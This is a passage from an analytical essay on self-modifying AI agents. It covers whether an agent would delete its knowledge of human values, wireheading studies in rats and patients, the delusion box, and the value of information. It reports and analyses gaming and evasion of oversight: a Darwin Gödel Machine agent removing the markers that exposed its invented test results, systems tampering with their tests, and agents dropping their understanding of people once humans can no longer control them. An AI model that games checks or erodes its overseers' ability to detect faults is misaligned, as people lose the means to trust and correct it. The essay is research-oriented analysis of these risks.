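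In the model, it has no particular reason to erase this knowledge, because keeping it is free. Real memory and computing time have other uses. Suppose that keeping a faculty costs *c*, that the agent will need it with probability *q*, and that having it when needed brings a gain of *g*, all measured by the agent's present utility function. The agent keeps the faculty only if

*qg* > *c*

Suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips and knows a great deal about what people value. While people run the factories, supply the electricity and can switch the agent off, it will almost certainly need this knowledge. If *q* is 0.9, *g* is 50 and *c* is 2, the expected gain from the knowledge is 45, which is more than *c*, so the agent keeps it. Later, the agent has its own mines and power stations, and nobody can help or hinder it. If *q* has fallen to 0.01, the expected gain is 0.5, which is less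 than *c*, so the agent does better by deleting the knowledge.

With these numbers, the agent should delete the knowledge only if *q*, the chance of needing it again, is below 2/50, or 4%. If keeping an archive takes only 0.001 units instead of 2, the threshold falls to one in 50,000. An agent with enough resources to ignore humanity would probably have enough to keep the archive.

Other considerations favour deletion. If the agent could relearn the knowledge at a loss of 5, instead of suffering the full loss of 50, the threshold would rise to 40%. The burden of keeping the knowledge, *c*, may also include the risk that it changes the agent's goals. If that risk adds 10 to *c*, the threshold in the original example rises from 4% to 24%. Even so, the agent would keep the knowledge while it depended on people, because the expected loss from deletion, 45, is far more than the new *c* of 12.

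The agent also has to estimate *q* before it deletes anything. To judge whether people could ever regain control, it needs to know what they would try and how much they would sacrifice, which is part of the knowledge it is considering deleting. If its estimate is wrong, it may have trouble noticing.

None of this gives an agent that wants people to flourish a reason to forget what people value, because it needs that knowledge to pursue its final goal. Its *q* therefore stays close to 1 however powerful it becomes. The agents most likely to drop the knowledge are those that only used it to deal with people as suppliers or obstacles. By the time such agents no longer needed it, people would already have lost their main protection against them.

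### Giving up exploration

Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent might remove a less obvious faculty, its random exploration. Designers often make a learning system try a random action now and then so that it doesn't settle too early on a mistaken picture of the world, but most of these experiments are a waste according to the agent's current beliefs.

Suppose the chess agent plays a random move on 5% of its steps and expects to earn 0.2 on each of those and 0.6 on each of the others. It therefore expects an average of 0.58 a step, or 5.8 in total. It expects to raise this total to 6 by deleting the random moves, so it deletes them. If an opening it has never tried would earn 0.8 a step, it may now never find out.

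The agent removes only the exploration that its own beliefs don't justify, so it will still try an unfamiliar opening if it thinks the chance of finding something better makes that worthwhile. Removing the rest is most harmful when those beliefs are overconfident. By a similar argument, an agent whose designers want it to keep learning what to value may prefer to stop at the values it has.

### Bostrom's exceptions

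Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself, so nobody in their model can inspect the agent and treat it differently based on what they find. Some of the exceptions to goal preservation that Bostrom lists in *The Superintelligent Will* involve people or agents who can see an agent's goals. Such an agent may gain by coming to value keeping its word, because others will then trust it enough to accept bargains they would otherwise refuse. Others may also have preferences about the agent's goals and reward it for changing them.

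For example, a sponsor might offer the chess agent better hardware if its code shows that it now values checkers too. If the agent would then spend some of its time on checkers but still earn 0.7 a step at chess, the change is worth 7 by its present function. A realistic agent would accept, because giving its later self a slightly different goal would serve its present one.

Two of Bostrom's other exceptions would apply even if nobody were observing the agent. First, an agent can have a final goal about its own goals, as a person might want to become more compassionate as an end in itself. Second, an agent may do better with a simpler utility function if part of its current one takes up a lot of storage and will hardly ever affect a decision. The same tradeoff between storage and usefulness can lead it to drop a faculty.

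Bostrom also gives reasons why an agent might not want a better mind. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own intelligence. If knowledge takes time to acquire or space to store, an agent may prefer to have less of it, and some agents may have a final goal of not knowing certain things. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

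The sea squirt illustrates the keep-or-drop rule, although its behavior evolved and involves no calculation by the animal. Once the larva has settled, it has little use for the brain that helped it travel, and nervous tissue uses a lot of energy. It can give up that brain because it has so little to do from then on. By contrast, an agent that has just escaped human interference and plans to build factories across the solar system has more to think about than before, even if less of it concerns people.

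### How small mistakes can add up

The realistic agent in Theorem 16 never makes a mistake. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that fall slightly short of this in one of four ways. The agent sometimes chooses an action that isn't quite the best, has a slightly wrong utility function, has slightly inaccurate beliefs, or discounts the future too heavily.

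A wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or a wrong discount factor does some damage, but the ability to self-modify doesn't add to it. An agent with one of these faults still chooses perfectly by its own standards. Each successor is as good as the last by those standards, so the gap between the agent's standards and the correct ones doesn't grow. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of at most 0.01 in the utility function can lower the agent's total utility by at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. An error of 0.01 in its beliefs can lower it by at most about 1.65.

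Self-modification is much more dangerous when the agent chooses imperfectly. Suppose the agent always picks an action whose value is within 0.1 of the best. Losing every game from step 45 onwards would be a loss of 10 measured at step 45, but only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, measured at step 1. The agent may therefore install a successor that plays perfectly for 44 steps and then loses every game. An agent that couldn't modify itself, and stayed within 0.1 of the best at every step, would never lose more than 0.1 from any step onwards.

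In general, if the agent's choices are within ε of the best and its discount factor is γ, the loss it may suffer from step *t* onwards is

min( ε / γ^(*t* − 1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The first term grows exponentially until it reaches the second, which is the maximum possible loss. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error of 0.1 takes nearly 700 steps to allow a total loss.

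This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly careless agent would end up this way. They assume that the agent can change anything about itself and that no human steps in to correct it. An agent that really cares so little about step 45 has also lost almost nothing by its own standards. The result matters most when designers care about the distant future and added the discount factor only to make the calculation manageable.

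It might help if the agent knew it was careless and was therefore more reluctant to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying this, but point out that the agent's reasoning about its own carelessness would be open to the same errors.

Steep discounting can even lead a flawless agent to give up a faculty it will certainly need. If understanding people will bring a gain of 10 at step 45, that gain is worth 0.097 at step 1, so the agent will drop the faculty if keeping it means a loss of 0.1. If it can't relearn in time, it will do worse at step 45 than an agent that kept the faculty, even though it made no mistake by its own standard.

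### Improvements that make learning harder

The agents discussed so far know, or think they know, what their changes will do. An agent that learns from examples usually has to judge a change by a limited sample of results. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) showed in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that several such changes can each look like an improvement but together remove the conditions for reliable learning.

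Their result depends on the capacity of the set of rules from which the agent picks its predictions. A common measure of capacity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can match under every possible labelling. For example, rules of the form "everything from *k* upwards is positive" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give any single number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative.

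A more flexible rule can match more labellings of the same examples. An agent with ten examples on a line might separate positives from negatives with a polynomial, raising its degree as needed to improve the fit. By degree nine, the polynomial can match any labelling of the ten examples, even one produced by coin flips, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly.

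The theorem concerns the guarantee that some number of examples will be enough for accurate prediction with high probability, wherever the examples come from. This guarantee survives self-modification if and only if all the rules the agent could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. The 2025 paper originally applied this limit to each set of rules separately. The journal version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), applies it to all of them combined. The correction matters because an agent that holds one rule at a time would meet the original limit, but could still switch to any rule after seeing the examples.

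To show that an agent would cross the limit, Wang and colleagues also assume that some available change always increases capacity without worsening the fit to present evidence, and that the agent's utility function includes a bonus for capacity. Every such change then raises utility, so the agent keeps making them and its capacity grows without end. Without the bonus, an agent might cross the limit, but the proof doesn't show that it must. Still, an agent that accepted Omohundro's argument for self-improvement might well value flexibility for its own sake.

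In one of the numerical experiments in the 2025 paper, agents that followed the destructive policies kept changing their rules and did increasingly badly on new data. Agents with two safeguards accepted a few early changes, and their error then levelled off at a lower value. This confirms that the effect can occur, but the experimenters chose the destructive policies to illustrate the theorem, so it is weak evidence of how often other agents would behave this way.

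The first safeguard accepts a change only if it reduces the error on separate test examples by more than chance could explain, plus a fixed margin. The second puts a ceiling on capacity. Together they limit how many changes an agent can make. If its error starts at 0.30, the lowest possible error is 0.10 and every change must remove at least 0.02, it can accept at most ten. An agent that wanted to keep learning would therefore have a reason to refuse some extensions of its own mind. It would also have to leave the safeguards unchanged, or accept only replacements that kept the same ceiling, because it could otherwise raise its utility by weakening them.

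An agent that trimmed its memory to save space could also become unable to learn something it could learn before, however many examples it saw. Wang and colleagues consider a learner that has to find the number *k* in the rule "every number from *k* upwards is labelled positive" but has switched to hardware with a fixed number of internal states. With enough examples, two training sets that require different answers will leave the learner in the same state, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

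These are worst-case results, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn. Large neural networks often predict well even when theory offers no useful guarantee. The results also assume that all the examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is seldom true of an agent whose actions affect what it sees. *Position* goes further, arguing that an agent's changes to itself could leave people unable to correct it, and that safety work should therefore prioritise "teachability tomorrow" over good behaviour today. Checking whether people could still correct the agent seems sensible, but the mathematics concerns prediction from examples, and an agent without such a guarantee might still accept correction.

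### From proof to trial and error

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Nobody has built a practical version. A proof would have to cover how the change interacts with everything else the program does, and even an addition that seems clearly useful can make a program worse, as when a tool for running tests helps one coding system but might hinder another.

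Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The archive keeps weak versions too, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible.

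After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search, and the drop to 30.7% on the full set is probably partly due to the kind of overfitting that Wang and colleagues warn about. Much of the improvement was real, though, since the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having practised on it. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because the model making the changes dates from 2024.

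The language model never changed. An agent could alter its tools and working methods, but it couldn't erase anything the model had learned about programming or people, or change the process that chose parents and evaluated their offspring. Some descendants lost the ability to edit code, and that outside process discarded them. A realistic agent would instead use foresight to avoid such changes. The agents that broke themselves were closer to the ignorant agent of Theorem 15, because they didn't anticipate how their changes would affect them.

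Researchers have since relaxed some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, which brings it closer to Schmidhuber's ideal. This partly protects changes whose benefits appear late. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes other systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit their own procedure for making changes. These systems could become better at improving themselves, but they could also weaken a safeguard that had preserved their abilities.

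### Removed markers and forgotten facts

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in the language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes made up a test run with passing results instead of running the tests. The researchers made the program insert special markers whenever the model used a tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool instead of using one.

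The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided inventing test results, and ran the search for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent, because it had removed the code that recorded the markers used to check for invented results, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model still invented test results, but the check could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and this kind of tampering happened more often when they didn't.

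The episode resembles the chess agent's "return 1", but here the scoring rule stayed the same and the agent removed evidence the rule relied on. Its code replaced the markers with a tidier format for recording tool use, so it may have been trying to improve its records rather than escape the check. Either way, it removed something that let other people see one of its faults, not an ability it used itself.

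Language models that edit their own weights can lose knowledge more directly. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, SEAL, which reads a passage, writes its own training examples from it and then trains on them. As SEAL worked through a series of passages, its answers about the earlier ones got worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because a network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights. SEAL was rewarded for learning the new passage but not for remembering the old ones, and it never assessed whether an old fact was worth keeping. A model could lose some of its understanding of people in the same way, without the model or anyone else deciding that it should.

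A modest change in the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to a choice. One agent deliberately swapped its command for overwriting a whole file for a more precise one that replaces a single exact piece of text. Many of the later improvements built on this version. The agent gave up only a convenience, because it could still overwrite a file from the command line.

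## Electrodes in the brain and the experience machine

Wireheading means securing a signal of success, such as pleasure or reward, without the success that the signal normally tracks. The word comes from experiments in which rats, and later a few people, could send electric current into their own brains. These experiments don't establish that any capable agent with access to its own reward would wirehead and stop caring about everything else, though people who write about AI sometimes cite them to suggest this. One reason is that none of the subjects chose in advance to live this way.

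### What rats would do for a shock

The psychologist James Olds was giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he went home and announced that he had made a real discovery. Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), and Olds reviewed the experiments that followed in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958).

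In the standard test, a rat was put in a small box with a pedal that sent a current through the electrode for up to half a second per press. With the current off, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in their way, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on and the electrode in a rewarding place, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. Rats with electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, commonly pressed about 5,000 times an hour, and the highest rates were around 7,000, or nearly two presses a second. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes, the current attracted rats at 36 points, repelled them at 11 and had no clear effect at the other 29.

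Hungry rats learned to run a maze for the current almost as fast as other hungry rats learned to run it for food, so the pressing wasn't just a reflex. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had not yet felt any current on the fourth day when they made that run, so they must have remembered what was at the end.

Later tests measured what rats would endure or go without for brain stimulation. Some had to cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats endured much more pain for the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. One rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then continued at the same rate.

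But the grid test measured the rats' drive for food and for the current separately, so it doesn't show a rat turning down food for the current. The familiar account of an animal that presses until it collapses also fits some electrode positions much better than others. Rats with electrodes nearer the front of the brain often lost interest. One that pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

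At some points in the brain, the current also seemed to work through ordinary appetites. Some rats pressed more when they were hungry. A castrated rat with an electrode elsewhere responded to a weak current when its testosterone was high, but ignored a current more than three times as strong when its testosterone was low. This is hard to explain if the current produced the same pleasure every time.

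### The patients

The human evidence comes from very few people, all of them ill. The best-known records come from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, who began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. One of them, a 24-year-old man known as B-19, had epilepsy and depression. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that on three occasions he pressed a button to stimulate his own brain 900, 1,200 and 1,500 times. The session with 1,200 presses lasted three hours, an average of one press every nine seconds. He protested whenever the staff took the device away.

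In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) reported that the current made B-19 feel pleasure, euphoria and confidence. They were trying to change his sexual orientation. He was in police custody when he agreed to take part, so he may have felt pressure to tell Heath what Heath wanted to hear. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein later accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into the data. But nearly everything written about the programme in its first two decades had praised it, as Baumeister (2000) points out in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*.

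An earlier paper from Heath's programme, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, reported on two patients and concluded that people will stimulate themselves at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man, possibly one of the same two, who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. His favourite button made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep without warning, so he had a sensible medical reason to press it regardless of how it felt.

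The most detailed case is a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, found that it also gave her erotic sensations and that she had come to use it compulsively. According to their description, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to make it stronger. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent anxiety attacks and was almost completely inactive.

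While the current was on, her verbal abilities also got worse, her spatial abilities improved, and the left side of her body became weak and numb. She hadn't decided to give up any of her abilities. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that the brain produces "wanting" and "liking" separately, so somebody who presses a button all day may not be enjoying it. He uses "liking" for the pleasure of a reward and "wanting" for a pull towards one, often set off by a cue such as the smell of food. "Wanting" in quotation marks is not quite the same as wanting in the everyday sense, which involves thinking about a goal and how to reach it.

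In rats, a large system that uses the chemical dopamine produces "wanting", while "liking" depends on a few hotspots, each about a cubic millimetre in size. Injecting some drugs into a hotspot roughly doubles or triples a rat's signs of pleasure. Injected a short distance away, the same drugs can make the rat seek food more eagerly without any sign that it enjoys the food more. Dopamine never increases "liking", even inside a hotspot. Similarly, under some conditions, people addicted to cocaine will choose infusions of the drug over salt water even when the dose is too small for them to feel anything.

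This helps explain an old puzzle about the electrodes. In the 1960s, researchers found that the same current that rats worked to switch on could also make them start eating, drinking or mating. If the current had satisfied the rats, they should have had less reason to look for food. Berridge concludes that the electrodes certainly caused "wanting" but may not have caused much pleasure.

People with newly switched-on electrodes sometimes start wanting things that have nothing to do with the electrode. A German patient realised he had never visited Cologne Cathedral and went the next day. A woman with Parkinson's disease fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. According to *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, her new desires gradually narrowed into a shopping addiction. Neither patient seems to have been so blissful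 that they needed nothing else.

So the number of presses doesn't measure how good the current felt. It may still have felt good, since B-19 reported pleasure and the woman in the 1986 case reported erotic sensations. But Berridge's account makes it easier to understand why she asked to have the stimulator taken away. She could feel a strong pull towards the dial and still prefer, on reflection, to be free of it. If so, her behaviour is poor evidence that she had compared bliss with the rest of her life and chosen it.

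### Choosing beforehand

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked people to make that comparison before they had felt anything. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would think you were making a friend or writing a great novel while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He asked, "What else can matter to us, than how our lives feel from the inside?" (quoted on a University of Notre Dame course page). Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, and that this shows other things matter to us too.

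*If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) reverses the experience machine question. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged.

De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave. Only 13% chose to leave when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and half did when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

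If people refused Nozick's machine only because they valued reality, most of them should also have wanted to leave it if they were already inside. De Brigard attributes their responses to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the situation one is already in. He concludes that people's usual refusal to enter the machine is not evidence that they value contact with reality.

The philosopher Dan Weijers later put Nozick's original question to 79 people, and *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 16% said they would plug in. This allows a rough comparison with De Brigard's first group, 54% of whom wanted to leave the machine. If people only wanted to keep the life they had, that figure should have been about 16%. If they cared only about reality, it should have been closer to the 84% who refused to enter. Keeping one's current life and living in reality both seem to matter,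 although the two samples differed and De Brigard's groups were very small.

Weijers also tried to remove status quo bias by asking 82 other people what a man called Boris should choose, and 54.5% said he should choose the machine, up from 16%. But people may recommend to a stranger a comfortable life they wouldn't accept for themselves, so the increase doesn't measure status quo bias alone.

Some reluctance to switch may also be reasonable, because a person who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows, and one who enters it has to trust that it won't break down. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to his explanation of why people refuse. He also notes that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in experiences they know are simulated.

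The surveys don't contradict the electrode studies, because someone could sincerely refuse the machine and still press a button all day if she woke up with an electrode in her head. Her choice before exposure can differ from her behavior afterward, and an agent deciding whether to modify itself is choosing before exposure.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked the second question about idealised artificial agents. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that sits between the agent and the world and can change anything the agent observes. The agent programs the box, so it can leave its observations unchanged or show itself a perfect score.

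| Agent | What it gets utility from | What it does with the box | What it can still observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Sets its reward to the maximum | Everything except its true reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match its goal | Shows itself those observations | Only what the box shows |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Shows itself something predictable | Only what the box shows |
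| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out ways the world might be | Avoids relying on it | Everything |

Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent is playing chess for an average reward of 0.6 a step, and thinks there is a probability *p* that the box exists and works. Trying to use the box is worth at least *p* a step. Ignoring it is worth 0.6 if the box exists and, on the most generous assumption, 1 if it doesn't. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

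*p* > 0.6*p* + (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 71%.

The goal-seeking agent may need far less confidence that the box works. It can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose its goal is to see a finished house. If it could build one in ten steps or use the box to show itself one in three, it would use the box even if it thought the box had only a 1% chance of working. Delay divides the value of the fake house by 8 and the value of the real one by 1,024, so any probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

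The knowledge-seeking agent has no such shortcut. If it thinks the world could be any of eight equally likely ways, a good experiment might rule out four of them. But if it programs the box to show a cat, it will see a cat in all eight cases and rule out nothing. In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that an agent can't give itself new knowledge by planting it in the world, because it already knows what it planted. He suspects that seeking knowledge may be the only interesting goal an agent can't fake.

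It matters here that the agent wants knowledge and not just correct predictions, because an agent that wanted only to predict well could move somewhere dark and silent, where its predictions would always be correct.

Even the knowledge-seeking agent can mistake noise for information, because its 2011 version assumes that the world contains no real randomness. Orseau admits that it might watch a detuned television forever, since the next pattern of dots is always a surprise. He was then finishing a new version with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that was meant to handle random environments. The original argument is informal, and its conclusion is only that an agent that already knows how its environment works would not use the box consistently.

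Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI, because it does what its designers intended. That conclusion seems premature. The agent keeps its senses intact because it wants information, and it would study people for the same reason. It might learn to predict them extremely well without caring what happened to them.

In a second set of arguments, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The reinforcement-learning agent can have the maximum reward forever as long as nobody changes it, so unlike the inactive woman in the 1986 report, it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It has good reason to keep its ability to plan and to understand anyone who might switch it off. The prediction-seeking agent is in a worse position, because the box that gives it easy predictions also hides approaching danger. The goal-seeking agent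 has a similar problem, and might seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before using the box.

### Reward, goal and evidence

The word "wireheading" covers several kinds of interference, which affect an agent's faculties differently. Suppose a head teacher wants her pupils to read well. If she takes a drug that gives her the feeling of a successful year, she has stimulated the reward, but she may still know that half the pupils can't read. If she trains herself to care only about tidy classrooms, she has rewritten her goal, as the chess agent does when it installs "return 1". She still knows that half the pupils can't read, but she no longer cares. If she has someone alter the test results before she sees them, she has corrupted the evidence, and in time she may no longer know which pupils need help.

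Only corrupting the evidence takes away her understanding directly. She can avoid it if she judges her plans by what will happen to the pupils, because she can see beforehand that altering the results won't teach anybody to read. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives a similar answer to the delusion box, proposing that an agent's utility should depend on its model of the world and not directly on what it observes. If such an agent wanted a house, it would predict that the box would only show it a picture of one in front of an empty field, and would leave the box alone.

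One worry is that the agent's model may be wrong. Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems, such as shooting itself with a pistol it has mistaken for a hair dryer. This reply works for large mistakes. But an agent could have an excellent model of pistols and houses and still be slightly wrong about what its designers meant by "reading well", and that mistake might persist for a long time.

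### How far the comparison with people goes

Each idealised agent has a single utility function, which determines whether using the box serves its goals. The woman in the 1986 case both wanted the stimulator and wanted to be rid of it, and nothing in her brain determines which was her real goal. Her pressing therefore doesn't show what she had valued all along.

People also can't change one part of their brain without affecting others. Olds estimated that his electrodes excited cells in an area extending at least half a millimetre from the tip, which is very large compared with a single cell. The chess agent can change one line of code without affecting its understanding of chess. So the damage that electrodes did to people's lives doesn't show that an artificial agent would lose its other abilities by taking control of its reward.

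The cases also differ in timing. Ring and Orseau assume that their agents have already explored the world and can work out what the box would do before they use it. The rats and patients had to feel the current first, and it then changed what they wanted. Many real AI systems are closer to the rats in this respect, because a system that learns by trial and error usually has to stumble on a way to get undeserved reward before training can make it do so more often.

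In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported AI systems that raised their scores by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests their code had to pass. The coding agent that deleted the markers of its invented test results was an early case. These reports make it harder to dismiss the delusion box as a peculiarity of imaginary agents with unlimited computing power. A system under enough pressure to raise its score may do so even when that means not doing the task.

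Examples of AI systems exploiting faulty tests are much weaker evidence about what the systems want. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, so a system can learn to pass faulty tests without valuing high scores for their own sake, much as a student can learn to write for a particular examiner without caring about marks. It would be better evidence if a system went out of its way to get a score in unfamiliar situations, even when this interfered with other goals it seems to pursue.

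These cases also don't suggest that a system must become less capable to cheat. Most of them involve corrupted evidence, but it is usually the evidence that the people checking the work rely on, and the system's own information about what it did may be accurate. To fool a careful checker, the system must predict well what she will look at and what she will let pass, so understanding people may be more useful to a system that games its scores than to one that does the work honestly.

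## Agents that gain by not knowing

A system that cheats on a test does better if it understands the person marking it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a more general result in decision theory, a proof that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The proof depends on certain conditions, and when one of them fails, an agent can have good reason to stay ignorant.

### Why free information can't hurt

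Suppose an agent has to choose between a risky act, which yields 10 or 0 with equal probability, and a safe act, which yields 6. If it chooses without knowing the risky act's outcome, it expects 5 from that act, so it takes the safe one and gets 6. If it can learn the outcome first, it will take the risky act when that yields 10 and the safe act otherwise, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The value of information is how much more an agent expects to get by learning something before it chooses, which here is 8 − 6 = 2.

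Good's proof compares two quantities:

EU(learning first) = Σ P(answer) × max over acts of EU(act, given the answer)

EU(choosing now) = max over acts of Σ P(answer) × EU(act, given the answer)

Learning the answer before choosing can't give an agent lower expected utility than choosing now. Whatever the answer, the agent could still perform the act that was best without it, and doing so every time would give the same expected utility. It does something else only when the answer makes something else better. If no answer would change its choice, the information is worth nothing.

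The answer doesn't have to be fully reliable to be useful. If a report is right 80% of the time, a favourable one raises the value of the risky act to 8, and the agent expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. A report that is right 55% of the time would never change the agent's choice, so it would be useless but harmless. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents that learn nothing for certain, such as someone who glimpses a cloth's colour by candlelight. The idea is older than Good's paper. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note.

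The proof assumes that the information is free, that the agent will update its beliefs correctly and keep choosing well, that its goals won't change, and that nobody will react to its knowing. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" without such conditions. A less obvious condition in his formula is that the payoff depends on the act and the state of the world, but not on whether the agent knew the state beforehand. The formula therefore doesn't fit people who enjoy surprises or dread bad news.

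The philosopher Wheeler describes a common defence of the theorem, that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. The agent in the example should pay up to 2 for the answer and refuse to pay 3, and nobody would call that refusal a preference for ignorance. The defence works well when the cost is time, money or perhaps dread. But if anything that makes learning a bad idea counts as a cost, no example could refute the defence, and an agent can't use it to predict when learning will be a bad idea.

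An agent may also doubt its own reasoning. Suppose it thinks it has probability *r* of getting the answer backwards, so that it takes the risky act when that pays nothing and the safe act when the risky one would have paid 10. Its average payoff when it gets the answer backwards is 3, so learning first is worth 8 − 5*r*, which is less than 6 if *r* is above 40%. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that rationality can require such an agent to refuse free and relevant information. The agent could instead plan to ignore the answer, but if it doubts that it will update as planned, it may also doubt that it will keep to that plan. This reason for ignorance should weaken as an agent's reasoning improves.

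As for goals, an agent that expects an answer to change what it wants has the same problem as Gandhi with Land's pill.

### When somebody else reacts

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that knowing more can weaken a bargainer's position. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), the psychologists Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero give the example of a man who stares at his phone as he walks down the street. Everyone who sees that he isn't looking has to step aside for him.

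Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a more drastic case called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber orders a homeowner to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are fifteen minutes away. Refusing is dangerous, but so is handing over the gold, because the robber may then kill the whole family to get rid of witnesses. The homeowner has a drug that will make him wildly irrational for a short time, and he takes it. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee before the police arrive.

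Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will die if he stays sane. If he takes the drug, he may hurt himself or the children, or the robber may shoot out of anger, but he puts the total risk at 10%. Taking the drug is then rational. Like Bostrom's example of an agent that others come to trust, this case falls outside Everitt and colleagues' theorem because the robber reacts to the change.

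The homeowner could have protected himself in other ways. If his wife had set the combination and never told him, he would lack one fact but could still think clearly. If the safe had a time lock, he would know the combination and could think clearly, but he couldn't open the safe before morning. So an agent can decline to learn a fact, disable a faculty or restrict a future choice, and it gives up much more with some of these than with others. The homeowner gives up the most by taking the drug, because he loses his chance to notice an unlocked window or calm the robber down. He needs the drug only because he made no arrangements earlier.

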